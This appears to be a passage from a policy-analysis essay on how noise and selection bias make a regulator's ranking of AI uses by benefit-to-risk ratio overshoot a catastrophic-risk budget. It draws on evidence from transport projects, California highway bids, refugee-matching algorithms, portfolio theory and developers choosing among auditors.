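For AI uses, the correlation may not be positive. People often judge risk and benefit by their general feeling about an activity, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Someone who likes a technology then sees more benefit in it and less risk. For *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) had about 600 young Swedish adults rate 64 activities, from playing chess to taking ecstasy. Average ratings of risk and benefit had a correlation of −0.85 across the activities. Within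 one person's ratings, the correlation averaged −0.50. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found a correlation of −0.52 between perceived risk and perceived benefit across 71 statements about AI.

These are correlations between judgements rather than errors. Some activities are both safe and useful, which would produce a negative correlation even without any errors. But Skagerlund and colleagues point out that real risks and benefits should often be unrelated or even positively correlated, so at least part of the pattern is probably error. If assessors of AI uses share that tendency, their errors are negatively correlated, as in the top row of the table. Both errors then make the chosen use look better than it is, and both are larger than they would be if they were independent.

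Giving the benefit and risk assessments to separate teams might not solve this. When different groups of people rated the risks and the benefits in the Swedish study, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of −0.86, almost the same as when one group rated both. Two teams with the same feelings about a technology can make opposite errors, such as overestimating its benefit and underestimating its risk, even if they work independently. Professional assessors who work through explicit ways a catastrophe could happen may rely less on feelings than survey respondents do, but nobody appears to have measured the correlation of their errors for AI uses.

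If more capable systems are both more useful and more dangerous, true benefits and true risks are positively correlated. The true ratios then vary less, so noise determines more of the ranking. With a correlation of 0.5 and independent errors, the estimated ratio of the top use in the example is too high by a factor of 57 instead of 41.

### The bias a ratio has without selection

An estimated ratio can be too high on average even without any selection among uses. Suppose the true risk of using AI for vaccine design is 3 in a million, and assessors are equally likely to report 1.5 or 4.5 in a million. The average report is 3 in a million, so the risk estimate is unbiased. But if the benefit is known to be 60 billion dollars, the estimated ratio is either 40 or 13.3 billion dollars per one-in-a-million risk. The average of these is 26.7, a third higher than the true ratio of 20.

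If the ratio is 20, halving the denominator adds 20, while raising it by half subtracts only 6.7. EdoArad (2023) gives the general rule in *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)*. For a positive quantity, the average of the reciprocal is never smaller than the reciprocal of the average, and the two are equal only if the quantity doesn't vary.

In the comments on EdoArad's post, Stan Pinsent describes a case where the extra third is real. One charity buys bednets for 1 dollar each. Another will pay either 50 cents or 1.50 dollars, with equal probability. With a donation of 100 dollars, the first charity buys 100 nets and the second buys either 200 or about 67. The donor can expect an average of 133 nets from the second because the price itself is uncertain. The true risk of vaccine design, however, doesn't change with what assessors report, so the extra third in its ratio is an error. This comparison doesn't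 settle which average to use when the true risk is uncertain.

This bias grows very quickly with noise. If the risk estimates are lognormal with the correct arithmetic mean, noise of 0.3 orders of magnitude makes the average of 1/risk 1.6 times too high. Noise of 0.5 makes it 3.8 times too high, and noise of 1.0 makes it about 200 times too high. In the last case, a typical risk estimate is 14 times too low, and a few huge overestimates bring the mean up to the true value. Those overestimates do little to offset the low estimates when we average 1/risk instead of risk.

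The bias disappears on the logarithmic scale if the errors in log(benefit) and log(risk) both average zero, because the error in log(ratio) then averages zero too. The 20-use example makes this assumption, so its 41-fold overstatement is entirely selection bias. If the risk estimates in that example, rather than their logarithms, were right on average, each would typically be 14 times too low before any ranking, and the ratio of the top use would typically be about 580 times too high. Describing risk estimates as "unbiased" is therefore of little use unless the assessor also specifies the scale.

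Eliasson and Fosgerau separated the two effects in their simulation by choosing a cost error that made the estimated ratio correct on average before selection. This required cost estimates that were about 9 percent too high on average, with noise of 0.3. The understated costs they found among the selected projects therefore came from selection alone.

Taking a ratio introduces a bias that multiplies every use's score by the same factor if the risk estimates are equally noisy, so the ranking stays the same. If the noise differs, the ranking can change. Suppose two uses are equally good and both risk estimates have the correct arithmetic mean, but the noise is 0.3 orders of magnitude for one and 1.0 for the other. The noisier use's estimated ratio will typically be about 11 times the other's. This effect adds to the advantage that noisy estimates already have in any ranking, which titotal's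 *The best cause will disappoint you* lists as a separate harm from the overestimate of the winner.

Ranking public programmes by a ratio can favour those with uncertain estimates. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines US social programmes ranked by benefit per dollar of net cost to the government. Among eight programmes for people over 25, a package of employment support had the highest estimate, 1.39, with a standard error of 1.11. Health insurance for single adults had an estimate of 1.16, with a standard error of only 0.04. A government that chose the highest ratio would put its whole budget into employment support because of a difference of 0.23, about a fifth of the standard error of the employment support estimate.

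### Risk estimates near zero

The added risk of a use is the probability of catastrophe with it minus the probability without it. This is hard to estimate when the difference is much smaller than either probability. Suppose the true probabilities are 103 and 100 in a million, but assessors estimate them at 101.1 and 101.0. Both estimates are within 2 percent of the truth, but the estimated added risk is 0.1 in a million instead of 3, so a true benefit-to-risk ratio of 20 becomes 600.

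If assessors put the two probabilities the other way round, the added risk is negative, and the use appears to make the world safer. A regulator who allows all risk-reducing uses before ranking the rest would then allow it without comparing it to other uses.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they divide the extra cost of a new treatment by its extra effect. Wakker and Klaassen (1995) explain that if costs and effects have normally distributed errors, their ratio has no mean, because the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero. Averaging more of these ratios doesn't help, because the average of a thousand can vary as much as a single one.

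They advise against basing a decision on the ratio unless the data clearly separate the denominator from zero. Even then, the uncertainty can be large. For a small sepsis treatment trial with 25 patients in each group, their upper limit on the cost per life saved was more than five times the limit from an earlier, less strict method.

Other statistical methods run into the same problem. *On Parametric Confidence Intervals for the Cost-Effectiveness Ratio* proves that a standard technique, Fieller's method, gives a finite range for the ratio when the difference in effect is statistically significant and an unbounded one otherwise. In *Uncertainty of Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios*, Severens, De Boo and Konst (1999) used 10,000 simulated trials to compare Fieller's method with bootstrap methods, which repeatedly resample the data. Both gave unsatisfactory results when the difference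 in effect was close to zero.

A lognormal model avoids some of these problems, because its risk estimates are always positive and the average ratio is finite. But the model only works if assessors produce a positive number, and when they find no route to catastrophe, someone may record the risk as zero.

Suppose assessors hurriedly evaluate automated AI research and find no risk, although its true risk is 10 in a million. Dividing by zero makes its estimated benefit-to-risk ratio infinite, so it ranks first whatever its benefit. It also appears to use none of the risk budget, although it actually uses 10 in a million. Ranking by risk per unit of benefit instead avoids the division by zero, but the use still comes first, tied with every other use whose assessors found no risk.

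A risk estimate of zero also doesn't show how thoroughly the assessors tested the system. If 300 attempts to misuse it all fail, the true success rate could still be 1 percent, since 300 attempts at that rate would all fail about 5 percent of the time. After 3,000 failures, the corresponding rate is 0.1 percent. If assessors enter zero in both cases, they lose this difference, and the easiest way to get a use to the top of the list is to test it as little as possible.

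If the regulator replaces risk estimates of zero with a small minimum, the ranking depends on the minimum it chooses, and nothing in the assessment favours one figure over another. For example, assessors might find no risk in a modest use worth 1 billion dollars a year. Vaccine design has a ratio of 20. The modest use ranks above it with a ratio of 100 if the regulator enters a risk of 0.01 in a million, but below it with a ratio of 10 if the regulator enters 0.1 in a million.

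## Evidence from projects ranked by estimated benefit and cost

A government that builds a railway eventually learns what it cost and how many people use it, so researchers can compare the estimates behind the decision with the results. On average, projects that get built cost more and deliver less than forecast. Selection is one possible reason, but researchers disagree about how much of the gap it explains.

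### Deception or selection

Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, reported in 2009 that 90 percent of large transport projects worldwide had cost overruns, according to Vilkkumaa and Liesiö. The average overrun was 27.6 percent. In papers from 2002 onwards, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that honest mistakes can't explain such figures, because they should scatter around zero. They concluded that promoters deliberately understate costs and overstate demand to get their projects approved.

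Eliasson and Fosgerau showed that this inference is invalid. Honest errors would scatter around zero across all proposed projects, but researchers can only check the projects that governments built, and governments tend to build those with low estimated costs and high estimated benefits. We should therefore expect overruns among built projects even when forecasters are honest.

One objection is that politicians often ignore benefit-cost ratios, and some studies of road planning found that the ratios had little or no effect on decisions. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that estimates only need to have some influence on what gets built. Money is scarce, so cost nearly always matters. Officials also drop many ideas because of rough early figures, before paying for a full appraisal. The traffic forecast alone can cost several hundred thousand euros. Their reply is plausible but hard to test, because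 nobody finds out what the abandoned ideas would have cost.

They also derive a prediction that researchers can test on completed projects. If selection causes the disappointment and errors add to true values, the approved projects with the highest true payoffs should be the least overestimated, because they didn't need a lucky error to win approval. However, deception could produce the same pattern, because promoters have less reason to lie about excellent projects than about poor ones.

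The two explanations call for different responses. Flyvbjerg's group has suggested financial, professional and even criminal penalties for forecasters whose estimates are consistently biased. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö warn that if most of the disappointment comes from selection, such penalties will be ineffective at best and demoralising at worst. The penalties would fall on forecasters whose honest errors happened to get a project approved.

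Flyvbjerg doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to the selection argument, although he and his colleagues have answered other critics. Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted his argument but not his conclusion. Overruns alone don't prove that promoters are lying, though they may well be.

Eliasson, one of the two, later put more weight on incentives, which brought him much closer to Flyvbjerg's view. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (2024), he studied cost estimates for Swedish projects from 2004 to 2022 and blamed governments for in effect committing to projects before anyone had thoroughly assessed them. He argued that early commitment gives the people who would benefit from a project more opportunity and more reason to understate its cost and overstate its benefits.

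### How large selection bias could be

Eliasson and Fosgerau tested whether selection could produce overruns as large as the real ones. They simulated the selection of 100 projects from 461 proposed Swedish investments with increasing amounts of unbiased noise, treating the official appraisals as the true benefits and costs. When the noise rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the understatement of costs and the overstatement of benefits among the selected projects both rose from about 15 percent to about 30 percent.

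To test stricter selection, they then copied the list ten times to get 4,610 candidates, set the noise at 0.4, and varied the share of projects selected. When they selected 10 percent, costs were understated by almost 40 percent and benefits overstated by almost 30 percent. A project with an estimated cost of 100 million would typically cost nearly 140 million. For comparison, a review of 21 studies of real cost overruns found averages between 0 and 50 percent.

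So honest errors could produce overruns as large as those researchers observe. The simulation can't show that they did, because it compares simulated estimates with official appraisals and uses no data from finished roads. It may also understate the effect. Selection bias is smaller when the options differ more, and the appraisals probably vary more than the true values because they contain errors of their own.

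A government that is repeatedly disappointed might demand a higher benefit-cost ratio. In the simulation this made the bias worse, because a project is more likely to need a lucky error to meet a higher cutoff. Eliasson and Fosgerau also offer a general proof that a stricter cutoff always increases the bias, but it is incomplete. It shows that the bias rises for projects of any given true value, but does not account for how a higher cutoff changes which projects are selected.

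Suppose half of the projects are worth 0 and half are worth 100, and the noise in the estimates has a standard deviation of 1. With a cutoff of 0, the government approves all the good projects and half of the worthless ones, and the average overestimate is about 0.27. With a cutoff of 50, it approves only the good projects, and the average overestimate is practically zero. A higher cutoff does increase the average overestimate if true values and noise are both normally distributed. It can fail to do so when the candidates fall into clearly separate groups, as AI uses might if some offer no realistic route to catastrophe.

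### Separating the two biases in California

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tried to measure how much of the cost overrun on real projects came from selection. They used 5,610 highway contracts that California's Department of Transportation (Caltrans) awarded between 2000 and 2014. For each contract, Caltrans engineers estimate the quantities of asphalt, concrete and other items the work will need, and contractors quote a price for each item. A contractor's bid is the total of these prices multiplied by the quantities. The bid serves as the estimated cost, and the amount Caltrans finally pays is the true cost.

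Caltrans received 32,619 bids, an average of almost six per contract, and chose the lowest bidder 86 percent of the time. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion and the final payments totaled $27.65 billion, an overrun of 11 percent.

The losing contractors never did the work, so nobody knows what they would have cost. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö therefore estimated systematic bias from 131 contracts that attracted only one bid. Caltrans had no bids to choose between on these contracts, so any average gap between bid and payment must be systematic bias. They found that removing this bias would mean raising each bid by 2.7 percent. Raising the winning bids on all the contracts by the same percentage accounts for $0.67 billion of the overrun.

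The single-bid contracts also showed that the noise in the bids had a standard deviation of about 13 percent. On the other contracts, the bids differ partly because of this noise and partly because some contractors really are cheaper. Knowing the size of the noise, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö could estimate the real differences. Their algorithm fills in likely costs for the losing bidders, fits the model to the completed data, uses the fitted model to improve the filled-in costs, and repeats until the results settle. They could then calculate each winner's expected cost, given its bid and its rivals' bids.

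| Source of the overrun | Billion dollars | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic bias | 0.67 | 24% | 0–45% |
| Selection bias | 1.85 | 67% | 49–82% |
| Unexplained | 0.25 | 9% | 3–20% |

On these figures, selection caused more than twice as much of the overrun as systematic bias did. But this result depends on the strong assumptions that true costs and bids are lognormal and that bids on the other 5,479 contracts had the same average bias and the same noise as the 131 lone bids. A contractor who expects rivals has more reason to bid low and recover the money later through changes to the contract. If contractors do this, the lone bids understate the systematic bias.

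The model also assumes that the errors in different bids are independent, although every bidder on a contract uses the same quantities from Caltrans. If the engineers underestimate the asphalt needed, all the bids are too low and no bidder gains an advantage. The noise measured in the lone bids includes these shared errors, so the model probably attributes too much of the overrun to selection. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö acknowledge that they can't estimate correlations from data in which Caltrans picks a single contractor each time.

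Another result supports their account. They adjusted each bid toward the Caltrans engineers' estimate for the contract, by an amount that depended on how widely the bids varied. This would have cut the overrun from $2.77 billion to $0.63 billion. The engineers make their estimates before work begins, so the improvement doesn't come from knowing the final costs.

The California study doesn't settle the argument with Flyvbjerg, because it concerns the choice of a contractor for work the state had already decided to do. Promoters could have exaggerated the case for building a highway, and these data wouldn't show it.

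### Choosing where refugees should live

In the transport studies, people estimated each option and then chose. Increasingly, a statistical model does both, and researchers often use the same model to predict how much better its choices will be. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined how common this is by searching ten years of *Management Science* for papers that estimated a model from data, used it to improve a decision and reported the improvement. Of the 55 papers found, 53 calculated the improvement from a model instead of from observed outcomes, and 35 used exactly the same model that had made the choices.

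Many of those papers gave no justification. The most common defence, in 25 of the 53, was that the model made accurate predictions, and 19 pointed out that the results were stable when the researchers varied the data. Only five made any correction for selection bias.

Bastani and colleagues tested the method on algorithms that now help several countries decide where to settle refugees. A model predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, and the algorithm assigns refugees to maximize the predicted number of jobs within each location's capacity. Published studies had estimated that this would raise employment by 22 to 75 percent.

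The researchers built a simulation in which no assignment could raise overall employment. Each refugee's chance of employment was the average of two numbers, one for the refugee and one for the location. Moving one refugee to a better location therefore moved another to a worse one, and the second lost exactly as much as the first gained. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, assigned another 1,000 to 43 locations, and repeated the assignment 250 times with new refugees. The type of model used in the best-known study predicted an employment gain of around 60 percent, when the true gain was zero.

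Evaluating the choices with a second model, trained on separate data, can fail because the second model may repeat the first one's mistake. Bastani and colleagues show how this happens. Suppose a drug's effect increases with the dose up to 99 percent of the maximum, then falls to nothing at the maximum. A straight line fitted to data from all doses fits very well, with a typical error of about 6 percent of the best possible effect. The line recommends the maximum dose and predicts almost the full effect, but the patient gets none. A second researcher with new data would fit the same line and wrongly confirm the prediction.

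Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), who developed the original refugee algorithm, then checked it against real outcomes in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They used records from a large US resettlement agency that had placed these refugees more or less at random, so some had gone by chance to the location the algorithm would have chosen. Those refugees' employment shows how good the algorithm's choices were. The method gives each of them more weight the less likely their placement was, so that they also represent everyone else. It avoids the model's errors but is very noisy, because with 43 equally likely locations, only about 23 refugees in 1,000 would have a matching placement.

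The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points. The employment rate without the algorithm was about 34 percent in both sets of data.

| Method | Gain, original data | 95% confidence interval | Gain, 2016 data | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own prediction | 13.2 | not given | 8.4 | not given |
| Real outcomes only | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 | 4.3 | −7.0 to 15.7 |
| Model corrected by real outcomes | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 | 8.5 | 0.0 to 17.0 |
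| Same, with weights for each location | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 | 8.6 | 2.4 to 14.8 |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that selection bias did not produce the gains they originally reported. They suggest that their models made conservative predictions that understated the differences between locations, which would have offset the bias. The estimates centre near the original prediction, but most of the intervals also include a gain half as large, and several include zero. The methods also share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between methods that used separate data.

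The two papers are compatible. Bastani and colleagues showed that the old method can report a large gain when there is none, but said this did not prove the algorithm ineffective. In a footnote, they credited the newer estimates with establishing the gains rigorously. The original prediction was probably about right, but nobody could have known that from the method that produced it.

### A noisy ranking can still be useful

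Flyvbjerg concluded from the size of forecasting errors that cost-benefit analysis is strongly misleading, which he summed up as garbage in, garbage out. Eliasson and Fosgerau disagree. In their simulation, the projects selected by rank had a much higher average benefit-cost ratio than projects chosen at random, even with considerable noise. Choosing 100 projects at random would capture about 22 percent of the true top 100, and selecting by rank captured far more.

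The refugee results, which use real outcomes, support the same conclusion. Past placements were close to random, so the results compare random choice with choice by noisy predictions, which probably did better.

For normally distributed values and equally noisy estimates, choosing by rank achieves a fraction τ / √(τ² + σ²) of the improvement over random choice that perfect information would allow, where τ is the spread of true values and σ is the spread of the noise. The fraction is 71 percent if the two are equal and 32 percent if the noise is three times the spread of true values. In the second case, the estimated values at the top of the list would be about ten times as far above average as the true ones, so a ranking can be useful even when its estimates are badly inflated.

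Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that selected projects are better on average than random ones at any level of noise, but they assume that the noise has the same distribution for every project, whatever its true value. AI uses may not satisfy this assumption, and if the most dangerous uses are also the hardest to assess, ranking can be worse than choosing at random. For example, a regulator might rank ten well-understood uses, whose ratios assessors know exactly, against ten poorly understood ones, whose true ratios are ten times worse and whose estimates have noise of two orders of magnitude. One of the poorly understood uses would come first about 97 percent of the time, whereas choosing at random would give the regulator one of the better uses half the time.

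### What carries over to AI uses

Caltrans knew what it had paid, and the resettlement agency knew who had found a job within a few months. A regulator of AI uses could check benefits similarly, but it can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, so it would miss the larger part of the error, which is in the risk estimates. In the earlier example with 20 uses and independent errors, the top use delivers about a quarter less benefit than estimated, while its risk is 30 times higher than estimated. A regulator who audited only the benefits would find a modest shortfall and might conclude that the ranking was working well.

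Developers who estimate the risks of their own uses are in the same position as Flyvbjerg's promoters, because a low estimate helps get a use allowed. Deception and selection then reinforce each other. Suppose 20 uses are equally good, 15 developers report the risk accurately, and five report a tenth of it. Across all 20 uses, risk is understated by a geometric mean factor of 1.8. But the five understated uses rank first, and their risks are understated by a factor of ten. Multiplying every risk estimate by 1.8 would leave those five in front, with their risks still understated by a factor of 5.6.

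Selection can also happen before the regulator sees any estimates. A developer might test ten equally good sets of safeguards against the same simulated attacks, keep the set with the lowest measured risk, and report that measurement. With noise of half an order of magnitude, the reported risk would typically be about a sixth of the true risk. To the regulator, this would look like systematic bias, but an investigation would find no dishonesty. As in the refugee studies, the mistake is to use the same measurement for choosing and for evaluating.

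Eliasson's point about early commitment also applies here. A developer who has already built a product and signed up customers has more to lose from a high risk estimate than one who is still deciding whether to build it.

A regulator could still use the idea behind the single-bid contracts to find out where its errors come from. It could ask a better-informed team to reassess a random sample of all the candidates, including refused ones, and the uses at the top of the list. The average correction in the random sample would measure systematic bias, and any further correction at the top would measure selection bias. Both corrections would be too small if the second team shared the first team's assumptions, such as how many groups want to cause a catastrophe.

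## Why the chosen uses tend to exceed the risk budget

A company that picks a disappointing project usually still does better than if it had picked at random. A regulator with a fixed budget for catastrophic risk has a harder problem, because its estimates also determine how many uses it allows. When a use's risk is understated, it takes up too little of the budget, which leaves room for another use whose risk is probably understated too.

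### Twenty uses and a budget for one

Suppose twenty uses are equally beneficial and each truly adds a risk of 10 in a million a year. Assessors estimate half of these risks at 1 in a million, ten times too low, and the other half at 100 in a million, ten times too high. The budget is 10 in a million, which is enough for one use at its true risk.

Because the benefits are equal, the ten uses with low risk estimates have the highest benefit-to-risk ratios. Their estimated risks add up to 10 in a million, so the regulator allows all ten and believes it has used the whole budget. Their true total risk is 100 in a million, which is ten times the limit.

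The full set of estimates does not show this. The errors cancel on the logarithmic scale, and the twenty estimates add up to 1,010 in a million, but the true total is 200. An auditor who checked the whole list would conclude that the assessors had overstated the risk about fivefold. If the regulator then divided every estimate by five, it would allow the same ten uses and believe they took up only a fifth of the budget.

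The benefits give no warning either, because all ten uses deliver their full benefit.

The chosen uses can exceed the risk budget even if the regulator doesn't rank them. If the regulator considered the twenty uses in random order and skipped any that didn't fit, it would end up with the same ten, because a use estimated at 100 in a million never fits. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, point out that when any rule compares estimated costs with a budget, the options that pass tend to be those with underestimated costs, even if every estimate is unbiased.

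Overspending is worst when the budget is small compared with the total risk of all the proposed uses, as a strict limit on catastrophes would probably be. With a budget of 100 in a million, the regulator would still allow only the ten uses with low estimates, and their true total risk would equal the budget. With a budget of 1,010 in a million, it would allow all twenty, and their true total risk would be about a fifth of the budget.

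In some problems, the chooser can repair the mistake afterwards. *Branch & Learn with Post-hoc Correction for Predict+Optimize with Unknown Parameters in Constraints* (2023) considers a knapsack packed using estimated weights. If the true total weight exceeds the limit, one remedy is to remove the items with the least value per unit of weight until the rest fit, with a fixed penalty for each removal. A regulator of AI uses can't do this, because it never learns the true risks.

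### How large the overspending can be

In the twenty-use case, no estimate is more than ten times too low, but when the errors in the logarithms of the estimates are normally distributed, an estimate can be too low by any factor. Suppose these errors average zero and a regulator has a large pool of uses with equal benefits and equal true risks. The regulator allows the uses with the lowest risk estimates until those estimates add up to the budget. The table gives the total true risk of the allowed uses as a multiple of the budget.

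| Budget as a share of the pool's true risk | Noise of 0.3 orders of magnitude | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 20 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 19 |

The excess is somewhat smaller when the uses differ in true risk. If the true risks have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the multiple of 7.0 in the table falls to 5.3, because some of the low estimates then belong to uses that really are safer.

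When more uses are proposed, the chosen ones exceed the risk budget by more, because the regulator has more uses with underestimated risks to choose from. If the pool becomes five times as large and the budget stays the same, the budget might fall from 1/20 to 1/100 of the pool's total risk. With noise of one order of magnitude, the true risk of the chosen uses then rises from 7 to 19 times the budget, even though no assessment has become less accurate.

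Kim and Jang found a smaller effect of the same kind. They simulated choosing a sepsis treatment strategy under a limit on the total amount of treatment, and the simulation let them calculate the true average amount each strategy used. A selection rule that relied on estimated averages chose a strategy whose true average was over the limit 4.6 percent of the time with seven candidates and 8.0 percent with 21.

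Developers can exploit errors in the risk estimates because they decide how many uses to propose. A developer could submit ten versions of vaccine design with slightly different access rules, and if each were assessed separately, the developer would have ten chances of getting a low risk estimate. Assessing near-identical versions together would remove most of that advantage.

Noise in the benefit estimates has the opposite effect. In Kim and Jang's simulation, the rule exceeded the limit 12.8 percent of the time when they added no errors to the estimates. Adding errors to the costs alone raised this to 14.0 percent. Adding errors to the outcomes alone lowered it to 6.3 percent, because the rule then more often chose strategies well inside the limit. Those strategies also had worse outcomes, so making benefit estimates noisier is a poor way to stay within a risk budget.

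Investors have a related problem when they use estimated variances and correlations to find the mix of assets with the least risk for a given return. *High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs* (2010) proves that this method underestimates the risk when the number of assets is comparable to the number of past observations. *Second Order Risk* (2009) tested the effect on real market data with portfolios of randomly selected stocks. In every case, the standard forecasts were significantly below the volatility that followed. Where the true risks were known, the forecast risk was even lower than the risk of the best possible portfolio.

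Risk in these studies means fluctuation in returns, so investors can find out within months that their forecasts were too low.

### Why a tighter limit helps less than it seems to

A regulator who distrusts the estimates might set a smaller budget. But with noise of one order of magnitude, cutting the budget by 80 percent, from 5 to 1 percent of the pool's true risk, reduces the true risk of the allowed uses by only about 46 percent, from 35 to 19 percent of the pool's total.

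Kettunen and Salo (2017), in *Estimation of Downside Risks in Project Portfolio Selection*, proved a similar result for organisations that choose projects under a limit on risk. They measured a portfolio's risk by the 5th percentile of its value, the level it has a one-in-twenty chance of falling below. A higher 5th percentile means a safer portfolio.

In the paper's main example, a decision maker chooses 10 projects from 40. The true values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the estimates add independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. The 10 highest estimates total 125.

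The usual calculation starts with an expected value of 125 and subtracts an allowance for estimation error. Ten independent errors have a combined standard deviation of about 6.3, and the 5th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. The 5th percentile is therefore about 115.

But the projects were chosen for their high estimates. Because noise and true values vary equally, on average half of an estimate's excess over 10 is noise. The ten projects are therefore worth about 112.5 in total, with a corrected 5th percentile of 105. On these figures, the portfolio has about a 70 percent chance of being worth less than 115, instead of the supposed 5 percent.

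Kettunen and Salo also proved that when the decision maker demands a higher 5th percentile, the estimated percentile rises by more than the true one on average. If every project has the same error distribution, the decision maker can't make the portfolio safer by swapping noisy projects for better-understood ones, so the stricter limit can only rule out portfolios whose estimates are too low. The portfolios that still pass have higher estimates, but part of that increase is noise. When the noise varies as much as the true values, each one-point rise in the estimated percentile brings only a half-point rise in the true one on average.

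This resembles the Swedish simulation in which a stricter benefit-cost cutoff increased the bias, except that the limit here is on risk. The decision maker sees the estimated risk fall and thinks the limit is working better than it is.

The proof assumes that the estimates are unbiased for each given true value, that the number of projects is fixed, and that all projects share the same distributions of true values and errors. It also uses formulas for normal distributions. The result is an average over repeated decisions, counting only those in which some portfolio passes. To calculate the correction, the decision maker needs to know how widely both the true values and the errors vary.

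Sometimes the usual calculation overstates risk. When Kettunen and Salo chose two small projects from three, it overstated the expected value by 0.60 but understated the 5th percentile by 0.08. The calculation leaves out what the decision maker already knows about such projects, so it makes their value seem more uncertain than it is. When selection is weak, this extra uncertainty can outweigh the upward bias from choosing the highest estimates.

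Their drug-development example shows how large this effect can be. A company chooses three projects from 12, and some of the value estimates are extremely noisy. The three projects with the highest estimates have an apparent 5th percentile of −509 and a corrected one of +44. If the company requires a 5th percentile of at least 50 and uses the uncorrected figures, it is left with three small projects with a combined expected value of 65. With the corrected figures, it can choose a different set worth about 200, so the errors made the company too cautious.

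A stricter limit can even make the estimated risk more accurate. In another example, half the projects had much noisier estimates than the rest, and the usual calculation was too pessimistic to begin with. Tightening the limit again raised the estimated percentile more than the true one, which brought the two closer.

The proposal for AI uses lacks this protection against noise. Kettunen and Salo's usual calculation subtracts more for a noisy project, while the regulator only adds up its best estimates. A use estimated at 1 in a million takes up the same amount of the budget whether that figure is accurate to within 10 percent or could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

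They also define risk differently, as the chance that a portfolio will be worth less than hoped. This risk comes from errors in the same value estimates used to choose the projects. In their 10-of-40 example, removing a project would lower the 5th percentile and make the portfolio less safe, whereas removing an AI use that adds a risk of catastrophe lowers the total risk. The proof therefore doesn't apply directly to a risk budget, although in both cases tightening the limit improves the estimated risk more than the true risk.

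### Choosing among assessors

The estimates used in the ranking may be biased if developers can choose their own assessors. In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which Senator McNerney's office describes as a voluntary framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and models. According to CIO Dive, a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. Neither law sets a risk budget, but a regulator with one would probably rely on outside assessors like these.

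Suppose that a developer commissions five independent assessments of the same use and submits the lowest, and that the assessments' errors on a logarithmic scale are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The lowest of five draws from a standard normal distribution averages −1.16, so the submitted risk is typically about 15 times too low. The developer would typically report a true risk of 10 in a million as about 0.7 in a million.

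| Assessments commissioned | Typical understatement, noise of 0.5 orders of magnitude | Typical understatement, noise of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1.9-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 3 | 2.7-fold | 7-fold |
| 5 | 3.8-fold | 15-fold |

Strict independence rules wouldn't prevent this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for independent third-party auditors and raises concerns about client revenue that could reasonably be seen as threatening an auditor's independence. Such rules are a sensible protection against auditors who want to please a client, but a developer can still get a very low risk estimate by hiring five honest auditors and using only the lowest of their estimates.

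The bias is largest when the assessors' errors are independent. If half of the variance in their errors comes from shared assumptions, their estimates differ less, so a developer who chooses the lowest of five understates the risk by a factor of about 7 instead of 15.

All five reports together would be much more useful than any one of them. If the errors are independent, averaging the logarithms of the five estimates reduces the noise from 1.0 to about 0.45 orders of magnitude without introducing a bias. The regulator therefore needs to know about every assessment. It could require developers to register each one before it starts and submit the result regardless of the outcome.

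The regulator could also assign the assessor. TNW (2026) reports that the scientific panel of independent experts under the EU's AI Act began on 1 June with 60 appointees. If a public body chooses the experts, developers have less opportunity to look for one who will give a low estimate of risk, although a single assigned expert can still be badly wrong.

### Errors shared by every estimate

Suppose assessors underestimate all twenty risks in the earlier case by a factor of ten because they rely on the same wrong figure for the number of would-be attackers. Each use now appears to add a risk of 1 in a million. The regulator allows any ten of them, and their true total risk is 100 in a million, again ten times the budget.

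There is no selection bias this time, because the ten allowed uses have the same error as the ten refused ones.

If the shared figure is wrong in the other direction, every use appears to add 100 in a million, so the regulator allows none and loses the benefit of the one use it could safely have allowed. If the two errors are equally likely, the regulator adds a true risk of 100 in a million half the time and nothing the other half. The average is 50 in a million, five times the budget, even though the errors average zero on the logarithmic scale. Their effects on the added risk don't cancel because an underestimate leads the regulator to allow too many uses, while an overestimate can't reduce the added risk below zero.

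Error shared by all the estimates also doesn't average out as the number of uses grows. If a regulator allowed 100 equally risky uses without selecting them on their estimates, and each estimate had an independent error of about 50 percent, the error in the total would be only about 5 percent. If all 100 estimates shared the same error, the total would be off by about 50 percent.

Kim and Jang tested how much error shared by all the estimates a more cautious rule could withstand. The rule accepted a strategy only if its estimated chance of going over the limit was no more than 20 percent. When the estimates understated every strategy's cost by 10 percent, the rule never chose a strategy whose true average cost exceeded the limit. It chose such a strategy 0.7 percent of the time when the understatement was 30 percent, 9 percent of the time when it was 40 percent, and 33 percent of the time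 when it was 50 percent. Understating a cost by 50 percent is an error of only a factor of two, which would be small for an estimate of catastrophic risk.

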